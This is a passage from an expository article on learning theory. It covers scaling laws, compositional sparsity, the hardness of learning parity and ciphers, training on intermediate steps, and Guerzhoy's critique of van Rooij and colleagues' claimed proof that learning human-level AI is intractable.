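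Language fitted less well. The exponent for GPT-style language models was about 0.076, which makes 4/α about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension of at least 90 inside GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. This agrees with the inequality but not the equality. Within a single passage of text they measured a dimension of only about 7, and they suspected that no single number describes the shape of language data. With an exponent of 0.076, the loss also falls very slowly, and halving it takes about 9,000 times as many parameters.

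*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) extended the idea to the amount of training data. It traced the exponents for both model size and data to intrinsic dimension in the regime where most real networks train. It also found that merging an image collection's categories into broader ones left the data exponent unchanged, which suggests that networks mostly learn the shape of the data and less about the particular task.

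Havrilla and Liao tested their formula on text. With s = 1, it predicts that the loss falls as n^(−2/(2+d)). They trained models with 125 million parameters on web pages, database code and simple machine-written children's stories, and estimated the dimension d of each collection from the activity in a model's final layer. The observed exponents were between 0.10 and 0.15, all within 0.02 of the prediction. The loss fell fastest on the children's stories, which also had the lowest dimension. Predictions for model size were less accurate.

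The agreement is encouraging but not a strict test. Any dimension from 12 to 18 gives a predicted exponent between 0.10 and 0.14, so a rough estimate of the dimension would have matched almost as well. The dimensions that Havrilla and Liao report for text, about 13 to 20, are also far below the 90 or more in GPT-2.

Inferring the dimension from the exponent has a similar problem. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) applies the formula d = 2/α to published scaling curves and describes the results as order-of-magnitude estimates. Two well-known studies of language models reported model-size exponents of 0.076 and 0.34, which give dimensions of about 26 and 6 for similar data. The explanation offered is that the first study trained its large models on too little data, which slowed their improvement and inflated the apparent dimension.

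Power laws can also arise without a manifold. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) describes a regime where the exponents depend on how common patterns are. If a few patterns are very frequent and most are rare, a learner that picks up the frequent ones first will improve along a power law, as Marcus Hutter also derived for a toy model in 2021. Some tasks don't follow a power law. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) argues that modular addition (clock arithmetic) lacks what the derivations require, and warns that dimension estimators can mislead on data with such symmetry. So intrinsic dimension clearly affects the resources learning requires in controlled experiments and for images, but its role in language is unsettled.

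### Functions built from small steps

A function can have a compact representation even if its inputs fill the whole space. One example is a function of 64 variables arranged like a knockout tournament. In the first round, 32 small functions each combine two variables into one number. In the second, 16 functions each combine two of those numbers, and after six rounds a single number remains. The calculation uses 63 functions of two variables each.

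If every variable takes ten values, a table of the whole function has 10⁶⁴ entries. Separate tables for the 63 steps have 100 entries each, or 6,300 in total. Errors in early rounds carry into later ones, but if no step magnifies the errors in its inputs, the final error is at most six times that of a single step.

*Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo et al., 2025) argues that compositional sparsity explains the success of deep learning. A function of d variables is compositionally sparse if we can build it in a number of steps polynomial in d, with each step depending on at most a small constant number of variables.

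They restate a 2017 theorem by Tomaso Poggio and colleagues about the number of parameters a network needs to approximate such a function to within ε. A shallow network, with one layer of units between input and output, needs on the order of ε⁻ᵈ. A deep network whose connections follow the steps of the function needs about d × ε⁻². For 64 variables and an accuracy of 0.1, ignoring constant factors, the shallow network needs 10⁶⁴ parameters and the deep network needs 6,400.

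The exponent is 2 in the tournament because each step has two inputs. *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025) gives the general parameter count as the number of steps times ε^(−k/r), where k is the number of inputs to a step and r is the step's smoothness. The count still grows exponentially, but with the number of inputs to the largest step rather than to the whole function. A function that combines ten variables in a single rough step (r = 1) still needs about ε⁻¹⁰ parameters.

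The benefit of depth is easiest to see with one variable. A pair of simple units can fold the interval from 0 to 1 in half, so that both halves map onto the same range. A second layer folds the result again, and after 20 layers the output zigzags about a million times. A shallow network of the same kind of units gains at most one bend per unit, so it needs about a million units to match the deep network's 40. Matus Telgarsky proved a general theorem of this type in 2016. In the same year, Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir found functions of many variables that a three-layer network of moderate width can represent, but that a two-layer network needs exponentially many units to represent.

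Poggio and Maia Fraser argued in 2024 that compositionally sparse functions include every function a computer can calculate in polynomial time. This implies that a deep, sparse network of polynomial size can approximate any such function. Danhofer and colleagues supply a proof, and Poggio's October 2025 paper, which lists the language model GPT-5 as co-author, gives a version that tracks numerical precision.

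The proof starts from a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape one cell at a time. We can draw the tape once for every step of the calculation, each copy below the last. What a cell contains after a step depends only on that cell, its immediate neighbours and the machine's internal state, so a few logic gates with at most three inputs each can compute it. If the calculation takes polynomially many steps, the complete drawing is a circuit with polynomially many gates. Replacing each gate with a few network units that do the same thing gives the deep network.

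This does not contradict Shannon's proof that almost every function needs an enormous circuit, because the functions a computer can calculate efficiently are a minute fraction of the total. The corollary assumes that the task is efficiently computable, so it cannot show that general intelligence requires few resources. A network of polynomial size can also still be very large. But the corollary does rule out the argument that neural networks in particular must use exponential resources on tasks that some other program could do efficiently.

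Network designers can build in some of this structure. In a convolutional network, the standard design for images, each unit receives input from only a small patch of the layer below. Danhofer and colleagues credit the success of these networks mainly to the small patches, not to the more familiar feature that the network treats every part of the image the same way. Language has no such obvious patches, and the researchers suggest that transformers compensate with attention, which lets the network draw mainly on a few earlier words at each step.

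### Hierarchy in the data

The theorems about compositional sparsity concern how many parameters a network needs, not how many training examples. Cagnetta and colleagues measured the number of examples networks need to learn a family of artificial tasks they call the random hierarchy model.

Each task is a small invented grammar. A category, such as "dog", can appear as any of m pairs of high-level features. Each of those features can appear as any of m pairs of lower-level features, and so on through L levels, which produces an input of d = 2ᴸ symbols. The m pairs that stand for the same feature are synonyms. The model also allows larger groups than pairs. The experimenters choose the rules at random, generate labelled examples and train a network to name the category.

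With 8 categories, 8 synonyms per feature (m) and 6 levels (L), an input has 64 symbols and the grammar generates 8⁶⁴ inputs, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷. In the experiments, which used smaller cases, shallow networks learned the task only after training on a substantial fraction of all possible inputs. Deep networks needed about as many examples as the number of categories times mᴸ. For the 64-symbol case, this formula gives about 2.1 million examples, which is 8 times the cube of the number of symbols.

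Deep networks manage this by exploiting correlations. A given pair of symbols at a given position appears slightly more often in some categories than in others, and its synonyms follow the same pattern because they stand for the same feature. With enough examples, the network can distinguish these patterns from chance. It can then treat synonyms alike, which in effect replaces each pair with one symbol and halves the length of the input. Repeating this at every level leaves only the category.

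Cagnetta and colleagues checked this explanation by swapping synonyms in the inputs of trained networks. The activity beyond the first layer stopped changing in response to the swaps once the training set was large enough for the network to learn the task. They also proved that a simplified network learns to ignore synonyms once the correlations become detectable. Depth alone was not enough, since deep networks trained in a "lazy" way, so that their internal features barely changed, needed exponentially many examples even when their layout matched the grammar.

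These tasks lack the usual properties that make learning easy. For some settings the grammar generates every possible string of symbols, so the data have no low-dimensional shape. Changing one symbol can change the category, so the function from strings to categories isn't smooth, and the category depends on all of the symbols. The hierarchy alone removes the exponential cost, at least for networks that learn features.

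In the model, each pair of symbols stands for only one feature, but real words and image patches are often ambiguous. The model's random rules also guarantee useful correlations, which an arbitrary task may lack. The number of examples needed depends heavily on the number of synonyms per feature. With 1,000 synonyms instead of 8, the number of examples grows as roughly the tenth power of the input length, and an input of 64 symbols would take 8 × 10¹⁸ examples. This growth is still polynomial, but no one could collect that many examples.

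### Networks with more parameters than examples

Earlier guarantees for learning compositional functions mostly assume a network with fewer parameters than training examples, because they use the number of parameters to measure how much the network could memorise. Large modern networks often have more parameters than examples. Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, instead measure capacity by the overall size of the parameters. They add up the squares of the parameters in each layer, take the square root, and multiply the results across layers, with a small adjustment for constant terms. A network can then be any width, provided this product stays below a limit.

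They proved that the error still falls at a rate set by the individual steps of the function. For a binary tree like the tournament, the number of variables affects the exponent only through its logarithm. This extends the theory to networks more like the ones people use, but the guaranteed rates are slow. If we know only that the steps are not too steep (s = 1), the formula gives the exponents below, shown with Stone's rate for functions with no known structure.

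| Variables | Guarantee for a binary tree | Stone's rate without structure |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | n^(−1/38) | n^(−1/33) |
| 128 | n^(−1/44) | n^(−1/65) |
| 1,024 | n^(−1/62) | n^(−1/513) |

With 64 variables, the new guarantee is slightly worse than one that ignores the structure, and it is better only with more variables. At that size, it would require 2³⁸, or about 275 billion, times as much data to halve the squared error. Older analyses that count parameters give a rate of about n^(−1/2) for the same tree, so four times as much data is enough. The slow rate is therefore probably a weakness of the proof, not a property of large networks. Huang and colleagues say that their bound is not known to be the best possible, and that it gives a slower rate than Stone's in the simplest case, a function with a single step.

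### Finding the small network

The guarantees for transformers, fully connected networks and norm-constrained networks all describe the network that fits the training data best, but they don't show how to find it. In practice, training uses gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters to reduce the error a little at a time and can get stuck or take too long. So even if a small network can compute a function, training may not find it.

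In the tournament with 64 variables, the 6,300 table entries are easy to store, but a learner that sees only the 64 inputs and the final number doesn't know which variables meet in the first round. There are about 10⁴⁴ ways to pair them, too many to try one at a time, so the learner needs a signal that identifies a correct pair independently of the rest, as the correlations do in the random hierarchy model. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) notes that a polynomial number of examples contains enough information to reconstruct a hierarchical task, but that extracting this information with standard training algorithms remains impractical in general. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some functions that small circuits compute are infeasible to learn from examples by any method.

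Showing the learner intermediate results can make the problem much easier. If the training data include the output of every match in the tournament, along with which inputs it used, the learner faces 63 separate problems with two variables each. Danhofer and colleagues show that any efficiently computable function is learnable if there are training examples for each of its small steps. They suggest that ordinary text, which often spells out the stages of an argument or a calculation, gives language models some of this help. They list as open questions how much of this help a learner needs and for which functions gradient descent can discover the steps unaided.

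## What remains hard to learn from examples

A few dozen examples sometimes contain enough information to identify a function, yet finding it takes an enormous amount of computation. The standard case is parity. Someone secretly chooses 10 positions in a string of 100 bits. Each example is a random string labeled "odd" if an odd number of the 10 chosen bits are 1, and "even" otherwise. The learner has to predict the labels of new strings.

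Anyone who knows the positions can compute the label in nine two-bit operations, so the function is compositionally sparse. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose 10 positions out of 100. A wrong choice gives the right label for half of all strings, so each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong choices. After 54 examples, the chance that any wrong choice still fits them all is about one in a thousand.

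The problem is hard because a nearly correct guess predicts the label no better than a bad one. A learner who has found nine of the ten positions is still right only half the time, because the missing bit is effectively a coin toss. The obvious method is therefore to try every possible set of positions. A computer testing a billion sets per second would need about five hours to find 10 secret positions among the 100, but about three trillion years to find 50.

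### Training a three-unit network

A threshold unit, the simplest kind of artificial neuron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a set level and 0 otherwise. No single unit can compute the parity of two bits, but three units can if two of them read the inputs and the third combines their outputs.

If some weights make a single unit classify all the examples correctly, a computer can find such weights in polynomial time. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that for a three-unit network, deciding whether such weights exist is NP-complete (NP-hard, and itself in NP), according to *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026).

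They add that this is a worst-case result, which doesn't imply that training is hard on the data people actually have. The theorem also requires a perfect fit from a network of fixed size, and a larger network can be much easier to fit. For example, a network with one hidden unit for each example labelled "odd", set to respond only to that string, fits any consistent set of labels without any search. This network only memorises the examples and is useless for predicting parity on new strings, but it shows that the NP-hardness depends on the limit on network size.

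### Learning from averages

A different kind of bound applies to networks of any size. For each example, gradient descent calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. It then averages these effects over a batch of examples and adjusts the parameters accordingly. In the 1990s, Michael Kearns introduced the statistical query model, which describes learners that rely on such averages. The learner can query the average of any quantity over all possible examples, such as how often bit 7 agrees with the label, but it never sees an individual example. Each answer is accurate to within some tolerance τ.

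For parity, these averages contain very little information. For any question the learner asks, at most about 1/τ² possible secret choices give an answer that differs by more than τ from an uninformative one. With a tolerance τ of 0.01, each question can therefore rule out at most about 10,000 choices, so going through all 1.7 × 10¹³ takes more than a billion questions.

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) gives a general bound. For k secret positions among n, the number of questions times 1/τ² must be at least on the order of nᵏ. This bound describes growth for a fixed k and omits a constant factor, which matters in the example because 100¹⁰ is about six million times the actual number of choices.

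A learner needs fewer questions when the answers are more precise, but estimating an average to within τ takes about 1/τ² examples. The learner can therefore take fewer steps only by using more examples per step. Barak and colleagues proved that for one type of two-layer network, a batch of roughly nᵏ examples is enough to reveal the secret positions in a single step.

The bound does not cover every form of gradient descent, because it allows the errors in the answers to be as unhelpful as possible, whereas errors from sampling are random. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) points out that an earlier theorem about gradient methods was stated for any error of a certain size but holds only for certain adversarial errors.

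### What networks did on small parities

Barak and colleagues tested how close ordinary training comes to this bound. They used strings of n = 10, 20 or 30 bits with k = 2, 3 or 4 secret positions, and 15 network designs, ranging from standard two-layer networks to a single unit with a wave-shaped response. For every combination, at least a fifth of the runs at some learning rate reached 100 per cent accuracy within 100,000 steps. The number of steps grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k, which is consistent with the bound.

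In a typical run, accuracy stayed at the level of guessing for most of the training and then rose abruptly. The researchers found that the weights changed steadily even while accuracy was flat. Their explanation is that the gradient is slightly different for the secret positions than for the others, so training gradually strengthens the right connections. Blind search could also produce a sudden rise, but it would sometimes succeed almost immediately, and none of a million runs did. Making the network wider shortened the training only up to a point.

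The difference in the gradient shrinks rapidly as the number of secret positions grows. With 10 secret positions among about 100, their formula gives a difference of less than one part in ten million for one simple starting network. Detecting it would require averaging over more than a hundred trillion examples.

The hardest case in these experiments, 4 positions among 30, has 27,405 possible choices. The 10-of-100 problem has about 630 million times as many. Training time also grew more steeply on longer strings, so the experiments give no reason to expect that ordinary training would solve the larger problem.

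### Gaussian elimination

A learner that can look at individual examples has a much better method. Suppose a string has 1s at positions 3, 8 and 40, and its label is "odd". Then an odd number of those three positions must be secret. Every example gives an equation like this in 100 unknowns, each 0 or 1. Adding two equations cancels the unknowns they share, so the learner can eliminate unknowns one at a time, as in school algebra.

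This method, Gaussian elimination, needs about as many examples as there are bits, and a number of steps that grows as the cube of the number of bits. For strings of 100 bits, about 110 examples and a million steps are enough, which takes a computer about a millisecond. The method works just as well with 50 secret positions as with 10.

The statistical query bound therefore limits only one way of using examples, and the problem itself is easy. Gradient descent can avoid the bound if it uses precise gradients from a few examples at a time. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon showed in 2020 that a specially constructed network can learn parity this way in polynomial time, although its starting weights are very different from the random ones normally used. An AI system that can write and run programs could also recognise the problem and solve it with Gaussian elimination.

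Elimination stops working if some labels are wrong. By the end of the procedure, a typical equation is the sum of about 50 original ones, so if 5 per cent of the labels are wrong, it is correct only 50.3 per cent of the time. The examples still contain enough information to identify the positions, but nobody knows a fast way to extract it. Researchers believe that even a very low rate of wrong labels makes the number of steps grow as n to a power proportional to k, as Michael Alekhnovich conjectured in 2003. The networks that Barak and colleagues trained also learned despite wrong labels, which is consistent with their learning from averages rather than exact equations.

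### Ciphers as unlearnable functions

The difficulty of learning noisy parity is useful to cryptographers. Suppose two people share the secret positions. To send one bit, the sender picks a random string of bits, computes the parity of those in the secret positions, and occasionally flips the result on purpose. She then reverses the result if the message bit is 1, and sends it with the string. The receiver knows the positions, so he can compute the same parity and recover the message bit, except when the sender flipped the result. Sending each bit several times corrects for these flips. An eavesdropper who knows some of the earlier messages has labelled examples, and could read later messages if he could learn noisy parity.

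In 1989, Kearns and Leslie Valiant used the same connection to establish a much more general limit. In a public-key cipher, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it. An attacker can encrypt any number of random messages and use each ciphertext and its message as a labelled example of the decryption function, which is easy to compute with the key. If secure public-key ciphers exist, no algorithm can efficiently learn every efficiently computable function, because it could then learn to decrypt without the key.

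*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) draws on work from the 1980s to show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some yes/no functions can be computed efficiently, but no polynomial-time learner can predict them noticeably better than a coin toss. These assumptions are unproven, and proving them would also prove that P and NP differ, but internet commerce relies on similar ones.

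The difficulty of learning decryption functions from examples is in one respect a stronger limit than the no free lunch theorems, which mostly concern functions with no pattern. A decryption function has a short description, and a learner with unlimited time could find it. However, people can't learn to break a good cipher from examples either, and cryptographers design ciphers so that partial progress can't be detected. According to the Ingenia theorem, a claimed proof from 2024, human-like behaviour is also intractable to learn from examples, but the existence of ciphers doesn't imply this.

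### Small error at every input

Learning noisy parity takes few examples but a lot of computation. Other learning problems require prohibitively many examples, even with unlimited computation.

Approximation theorems describe how fast the error of the best possible network falls as the number of parameters grows. Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, proved that for general classes of functions that networks approximate well, no learning algorithm can make the error fall equally fast as the number of examples grows. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (2025) defines the gap as the difference between the two rates. The sampled values may not contain enough information to find a good approximation, even when one exists.

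These results concern long-run rates, so they don't establish how many examples a particular task needs. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) derived explicit numbers of examples in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*. In their setting, the unknown function is a neural network of a known design, and the learner may ask for its exact value at any point. The learner must then predict the function to within about 0.001 at every input.

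A network with 15 inputs and seven layers of at most 45 units has only about 11,000 parameters. But when those parameters all lie between −2 and 2, the formula requires about 10¹⁶⁰ examples. This holds even if the learner uses randomness and chooses each example based on the answers to earlier ones.

The reason is similar to the dip in Bellman's grid. Each layer can make the function steeper, so a fairly small deep network can compute a function that is almost flat except for an extremely narrow spike, which the learner can easily miss.

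If the learner only has to be accurate on average, the number of examples grows polynomially with the number of inputs, because a narrow spike hardly affects the average. Berner and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 points from a function of one variable. Its average error was 0.0028, but its largest error was 0.19, almost 70 times as big.

They connect such isolated failures to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. The bound therefore affects how reliable a learner can be against an opponent who searches for its mistakes. It has less bearing on how competent the learner can be, since a system can perform well on nearly all the inputs it encounters without this guarantee. The bound can also disappear if the learner knows more about the function. For example, a polynomial in one variable with a known number of coefficients can be recovered exactly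 from its values at that many points.

### Training on intermediate steps

Noiseless parity becomes easy even for gradient descent if the training data include intermediate results. With 10 secret positions, we could show the learner the parity of two secret bits, then the parity of another two, then the combination of those results, and so on up to the final label. At each of the nine steps, the learner has to find which two of the values available so far produce the next. There are 4,950 possible pairs at the first step and 5,778 at the last, for a total of about 48,000 candidates instead of 17 trillion. The learner can also confirm each correct pair without having solved the remaining steps.

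Wies and colleagues proved that a simple recurrent network, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time, can learn parity in a polynomial number of training steps from examples that include intermediate results. Without those results, full gradient descent needs exponentially many steps, subject to the assumptions described above. They also tested a transformer the size of BERT, a language model from 2018, on strings whose parity depended on a secret half of the positions. It learned the task easily with intermediate results, but without them it had learned nothing about 32-bit strings after more than two million steps. They cite a similar effect in ordinary arithmetic, where writing out intermediate calculations raised a model's accuracy on eight-digit addition from about 35 per cent to over 99 per cent.

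Like the later result by Danhofer and colleagues, their theorem uses the outputs of a circuit's gates as the intermediate results and covers every efficiently computable function, including those that are unlearnable from inputs and outputs alone.

Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, showed that even a linear predictor is enough. Such a predictor adds up weighted inputs and picks the symbol with the highest score, so it cannot compute the parity of two bits in one step. But it can first write down whether both bits are 1, then add the two bits and subtract twice what it wrote to get the parity. In Malach's experiments, a plain network with 775 million parameters learned from worked steps to multiply four-digit numbers about as well as a transformer nine times its size. Poggio (2025) sketches a proof of a version of Malach's theorem for compositionally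 sparse functions, in which each operation becomes one symbol in the training sequence.

Kim and Suzuki studied how a transformer finds the right steps during training. In their model, a one-layer transformer can learn parity in a single update if it receives the correct earlier steps as input while learning each later one. If it has to rely on its own earlier steps, it needs log₂k updates for k secret positions, or five when k is 32, and an extra mechanism that blocks later steps until the earlier ones are reliable. These numbers are low partly because the researchers built the two-bit parity operation into the network, which only had to learn which positions to combine.

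Their experiments used more conventional training, on 100,000 strings of 64 bits with up to 32 secret positions. With 32, a network trained only on final answers never did better than guessing. A network trained on the steps, but using its own earlier outputs, got many of the steps right and still failed on the final answer, because early mistakes carried through to everything that depended on them. Either supplying the correct earlier steps or using the blocking mechanism solved the problem.

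All of these results assume that someone provides the steps. Malach calls the number of intermediate symbols the learner needs "length complexity". For parity on n bits, the method of Wies and colleagues uses about n symbols, and Malach reduced this to about log n. A more complex predictor can use shorter sequences, but it takes more examples or computing time to train. Wies and colleagues left open whether a fixed number of intermediate results, however long the string, would allow an exponential improvement.

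Intermediate steps can be hard to supply as well as long, because writing them can require knowing the answer. Only someone who knows the secret positions can label the intermediate parities, and the steps of a decryption would reveal the key. The theorems about intermediate steps are therefore compatible with the hardness results, which assume that the learner has no such help. For many ordinary tasks, the text that language models train on already contains these steps.

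A learner may be able to discover steps that nobody has written down. In 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues had a language model write out its own reasoning, kept the attempts that reached the right answer, and trained the model on those. This works if correct reasoning leads to correct answers much more often than faulty reasoning does. It would fail on the 10-of-100 parity problem, where any wrong set of positions gives the right label half the time. Nearly all the attempts kept would be lucky guesses, and training on them would teach the model nothing about the secret positions.

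## The claimed proof that learning human-level AI is intractable

Noisy parities and ciphers are hard to learn because a learner can't tell when a guess is nearly right. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that learning ordinary human behaviour from examples, which might seem much easier, is also intractable. The paper calls this result the Ingenia theorem.

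"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" responds to AI companies that describe human-level AI as the inevitable outcome of current methods. It accepts that human thought is a form of computation, so a computer could carry it out in principle. But it denies that machine learning can produce the right program in a realistic amount of time, and concludes that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which seems like a mind but doesn't work like one. If the proof worked, it would supply the lower bound that the argument from hard problems needs, because it covers every learning method, including those nobody has invented yet.

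### The engineer's problem

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She learns from examples that each pair a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors or bias, and she can freely use any learning method. Real engineers have messier data and fewer methods, so van Rooij and colleagues reason that a lower bound on her problem also applies to theirs.

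In the formal version, a situation s is a string of n bits and a behaviour is a string of m bits. The examples come from a probability distribution D. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours people might show in s. The engineer must produce a program A of at most K bits, where K is the memory she has available. She can write it in any language that can express at least simple neural networks, logic circuits or similar devices.

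The task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

for situations drawn from D. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the score of a program that picks behaviours at random, so A has to beat chance by ε(n). The learning method doesn't have to find such a program every time, only with probability at least δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of n.

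This is a very low standard. Suppose a situation is 1,000 bits long and there are 1,000 possible behaviours, 10 of which are appropriate in any one situation. A random choice is appropriate 1 per cent of the time. If ε(n) and δ(n) are both 1/n, the program needs to choose appropriately only 1.1 per cent of the time, and the method needs to find such a program only once in a thousand attempts. A suitable program is also guaranteed to exist, because the proof assumes that human minds are computational. The proof allows every candidate program to run in polynomial time, so the difficulty lies in finding the program, not in running it.

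### The reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance

The proof shows that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara proved to be NP-hard in 2022. In this problem, each example is a string of n bits with a yes/no label. The solver can draw examples, receives a number k, and knows that one of two cases holds:

- Some efficient program of at most k bits gets every label right.
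- No program of at most k bits is right with probability above 1/2 + 2^(−n^c), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

With n = 100 and c = 0.9, the second case allows an advantage over coin-tossing of about one in 10¹⁹. The solver has to decide which case holds, which can be hard even though the cases are so different. If the labels come from decrypting a good cipher, a short program containing the key gets every label right, but the labels look like coin tosses to anyone without the key.

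Someone with a fast method for AI-by-Learning could solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the two labels as the only possible behaviours, and set K equal to k. Choosing at random then scores 50 per cent.
2. Run the learning method on some examples, and test the resulting program on fresh ones.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the highest score.
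4. If that score is clearly above 50 per cent, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that no program of the permitted size beats chance.

In the first case, the learning method must sometimes find a program that beats chance. In the second, no such program exists within the size limit, so every program the method produces fails the test. For example, if the method succeeds once in 100 runs and its successful programs score 51 per cent, then 500 runs with 200,000 test examples each give the right answer more than 99 per cent of the time. The number of runs and tests grows only polynomially, so the procedure is fast if the learning method is. But Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, so researchers believe that no fast procedure for it exists. If they are right, there is no fast method for AI-by-Learning either.

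The last step assumes that randomised algorithms cannot solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time. Nobody has proved this, but the earlier results about unlearnable functions rely on a stronger assumption, that secure ciphers exist.

### Why current systems look successful

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that nobody can claim human-level AI is inevitable. They argue that such a claim requires a procedure that would find human-level AI in a realistic amount of time, and that the theorem rules one out. They draw the same conclusion about language, reasoning and perception individually, because each also has to deal with an unlimited range of situations. They also argue that building the parts one at a time wouldn't help, because a fast way to build and combine them would be a fast way to build the whole.

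The paper argues that current AI systems are not counterexamples, because each came from a fast procedure or from a slow one that somebody cut short, and so cannot have solved an intractable problem. It infers that these systems fail even the better-than-chance standard and are wrong in exponentially many situations. According to the paper, people overlook this because the usual tests are too easy and because AI researchers treat beating the previous best score as if it were accuracy. It also cites work showing that some abilities that seem to emerge in larger models result from the choice of metric, and studies in which stricter tests revealed that models behave unlike people.

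Those studies are weak evidence for the theorem, because any imperfect learner will do worse on tests designed to expose its weaknesses. A system can also be wrong in exponentially many situations and still be right almost always. For example, a program that fails on 2⁹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits fails on about one in 10³⁰. The prediction that these systems fail even the better-than-chance standard is much stronger, but it holds only if the theorem applies to human behaviour in particular.

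### One distribution or all of them

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof doesn't show that learning human-level AI is intractable, because it uses D in two ways. In the description of Dr. Ingenia's work, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the reduction, D is whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies, and the only restriction is that a computer can generate examples from it quickly. A method might learn human behaviour well and still fail on those other distributions. Step 2 would then fail, and the method would not help solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

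According to Guerzhoy, the paper's appendix requires the learning method to work "regardless of the distribution". He accepts that the proof can succeed with that requirement. But the task is then to learn any efficiently computable function from examples, which the results about ciphers had already ruled out under standard assumptions.

Human behaviour is much more structured. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, for example, and photographs of natural scenes have regularities that random pixels lack. A learner can therefore rule out most distributions in advance.

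Guerzhoy shows the gap by replacing human behaviour with the task of labelling the photographs in ImageNet. The proof uses no facts about people, so the same steps would imply that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable. But a convolutional network learned to do this well in 2012. He adds an even simpler task that is certainly learnable, deciding whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. He claims only that these particular tasks are learnable even though the same proof would apply to them, not that image recognition in general is solved.

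He compares the mistake to calling a particular satisfiability puzzle intractable because satisfiability is NP-complete. If each rule in the puzzle involves at most two switches, a computer can solve it quickly.

The theorem shows that every fast learning method fails on some distribution. The conclusion about AI requires every fast method to fail on one particular distribution, the human one. Similarly, an examiner might be able to find an exam for each student that the student would fail, but that doesn't mean there is one exam they would all fail.

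The paper's formal standard is probably easy to meet for human behaviour. In the example with 1,000 possible behaviours, suppose that nodding is appropriate in 5 per cent of situations, however long their descriptions are. A program that always nods then scores 5 per cent, five times the score for choosing at random. The engineer could find this program by counting which behaviour is most common in her examples. It satisfies the definition even though it is nothing like a human mind. This shortcut fails on the hard cases of Perfect-vs-Chance because the two labels are almost equally common there. A higher standard would exclude programs like this one, but it would not make the distributions in the reduction any more like human behaviour.

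Calling any single distribution intractable is also problematic. Guerzhoy notes that for any particular computable function, some model is a good one. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that a human-like program exists, so there is also a "learning method" that ignores its examples and prints that program, which is fast and always succeeds on the human distribution. Nobody knows what the method should print, but NP-hardness doesn't measure that ignorance. NP-hardness applies only to an infinite family of problems that one method must solve, so a proof about human-like AI would have to specify a family of human-like distributions.

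### What a repair would need

Guerzhoy thinks someone could try to repair the proof, but he doesn't claim that this would work. One requirement is a mathematical definition of "human-like", because a reduction can't prove anything about an undefined distribution.

A defender could argue that human behaviour is varied enough to be almost arbitrary, but the paper doesn't prove this. Guerzhoy says that such a proof would be very interesting. Requiring that a computer can generate the examples quickly is not enough, because that also allows distributions in which people regularly produce ungrammatical strings. It also allows distributions based on cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input in a way that is infeasible to reverse. Nobody has shown that unlearnable distributions of this kind arise naturally in human behaviour.

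The defender could instead look for an unlearnable part of human behaviour. People can follow algorithms, so perhaps the data include the inputs and outputs of arbitrary computations. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because working memory is small. They often use pen and paper, and if the data include what they write down, the learner gets intermediate steps, which can make learning far easier. If the data leave those steps out, the task may be impossible but uninteresting. For example, no learner can predict messages encrypted with a secret list of random digits if the list is missing from the data. People may also follow only algorithms that are already known, or close to known ones. The training data could then include code for those algorithms, which the learner could use.

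A repaired proof would probably also have to deal with inductive bias. The no free lunch theorems imply that no bias is best for every problem, but a particular bias may suit human behaviour well, as convolutional networks suit photographs. Guerzhoy concedes that we may never find a good bias for human-level AI, but says he knows of no proof that we won't. He also notes that inductive bias isn't directly an issue in the existing proof. The theorem covers learners with any bias, since it requires only that each learner fail somewhere.

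He rejects the claim that Dr. Ingenia's ideal conditions give a lower bound on the difficulty real engineers face. Perfect data make her problem easier than the engineers', but having to handle every efficiently sampleable distribution may make it harder, and van Rooij and colleagues do not rule this out. He does not claim to have shown that learning human-level AI is tractable, and he agrees with them that nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable.

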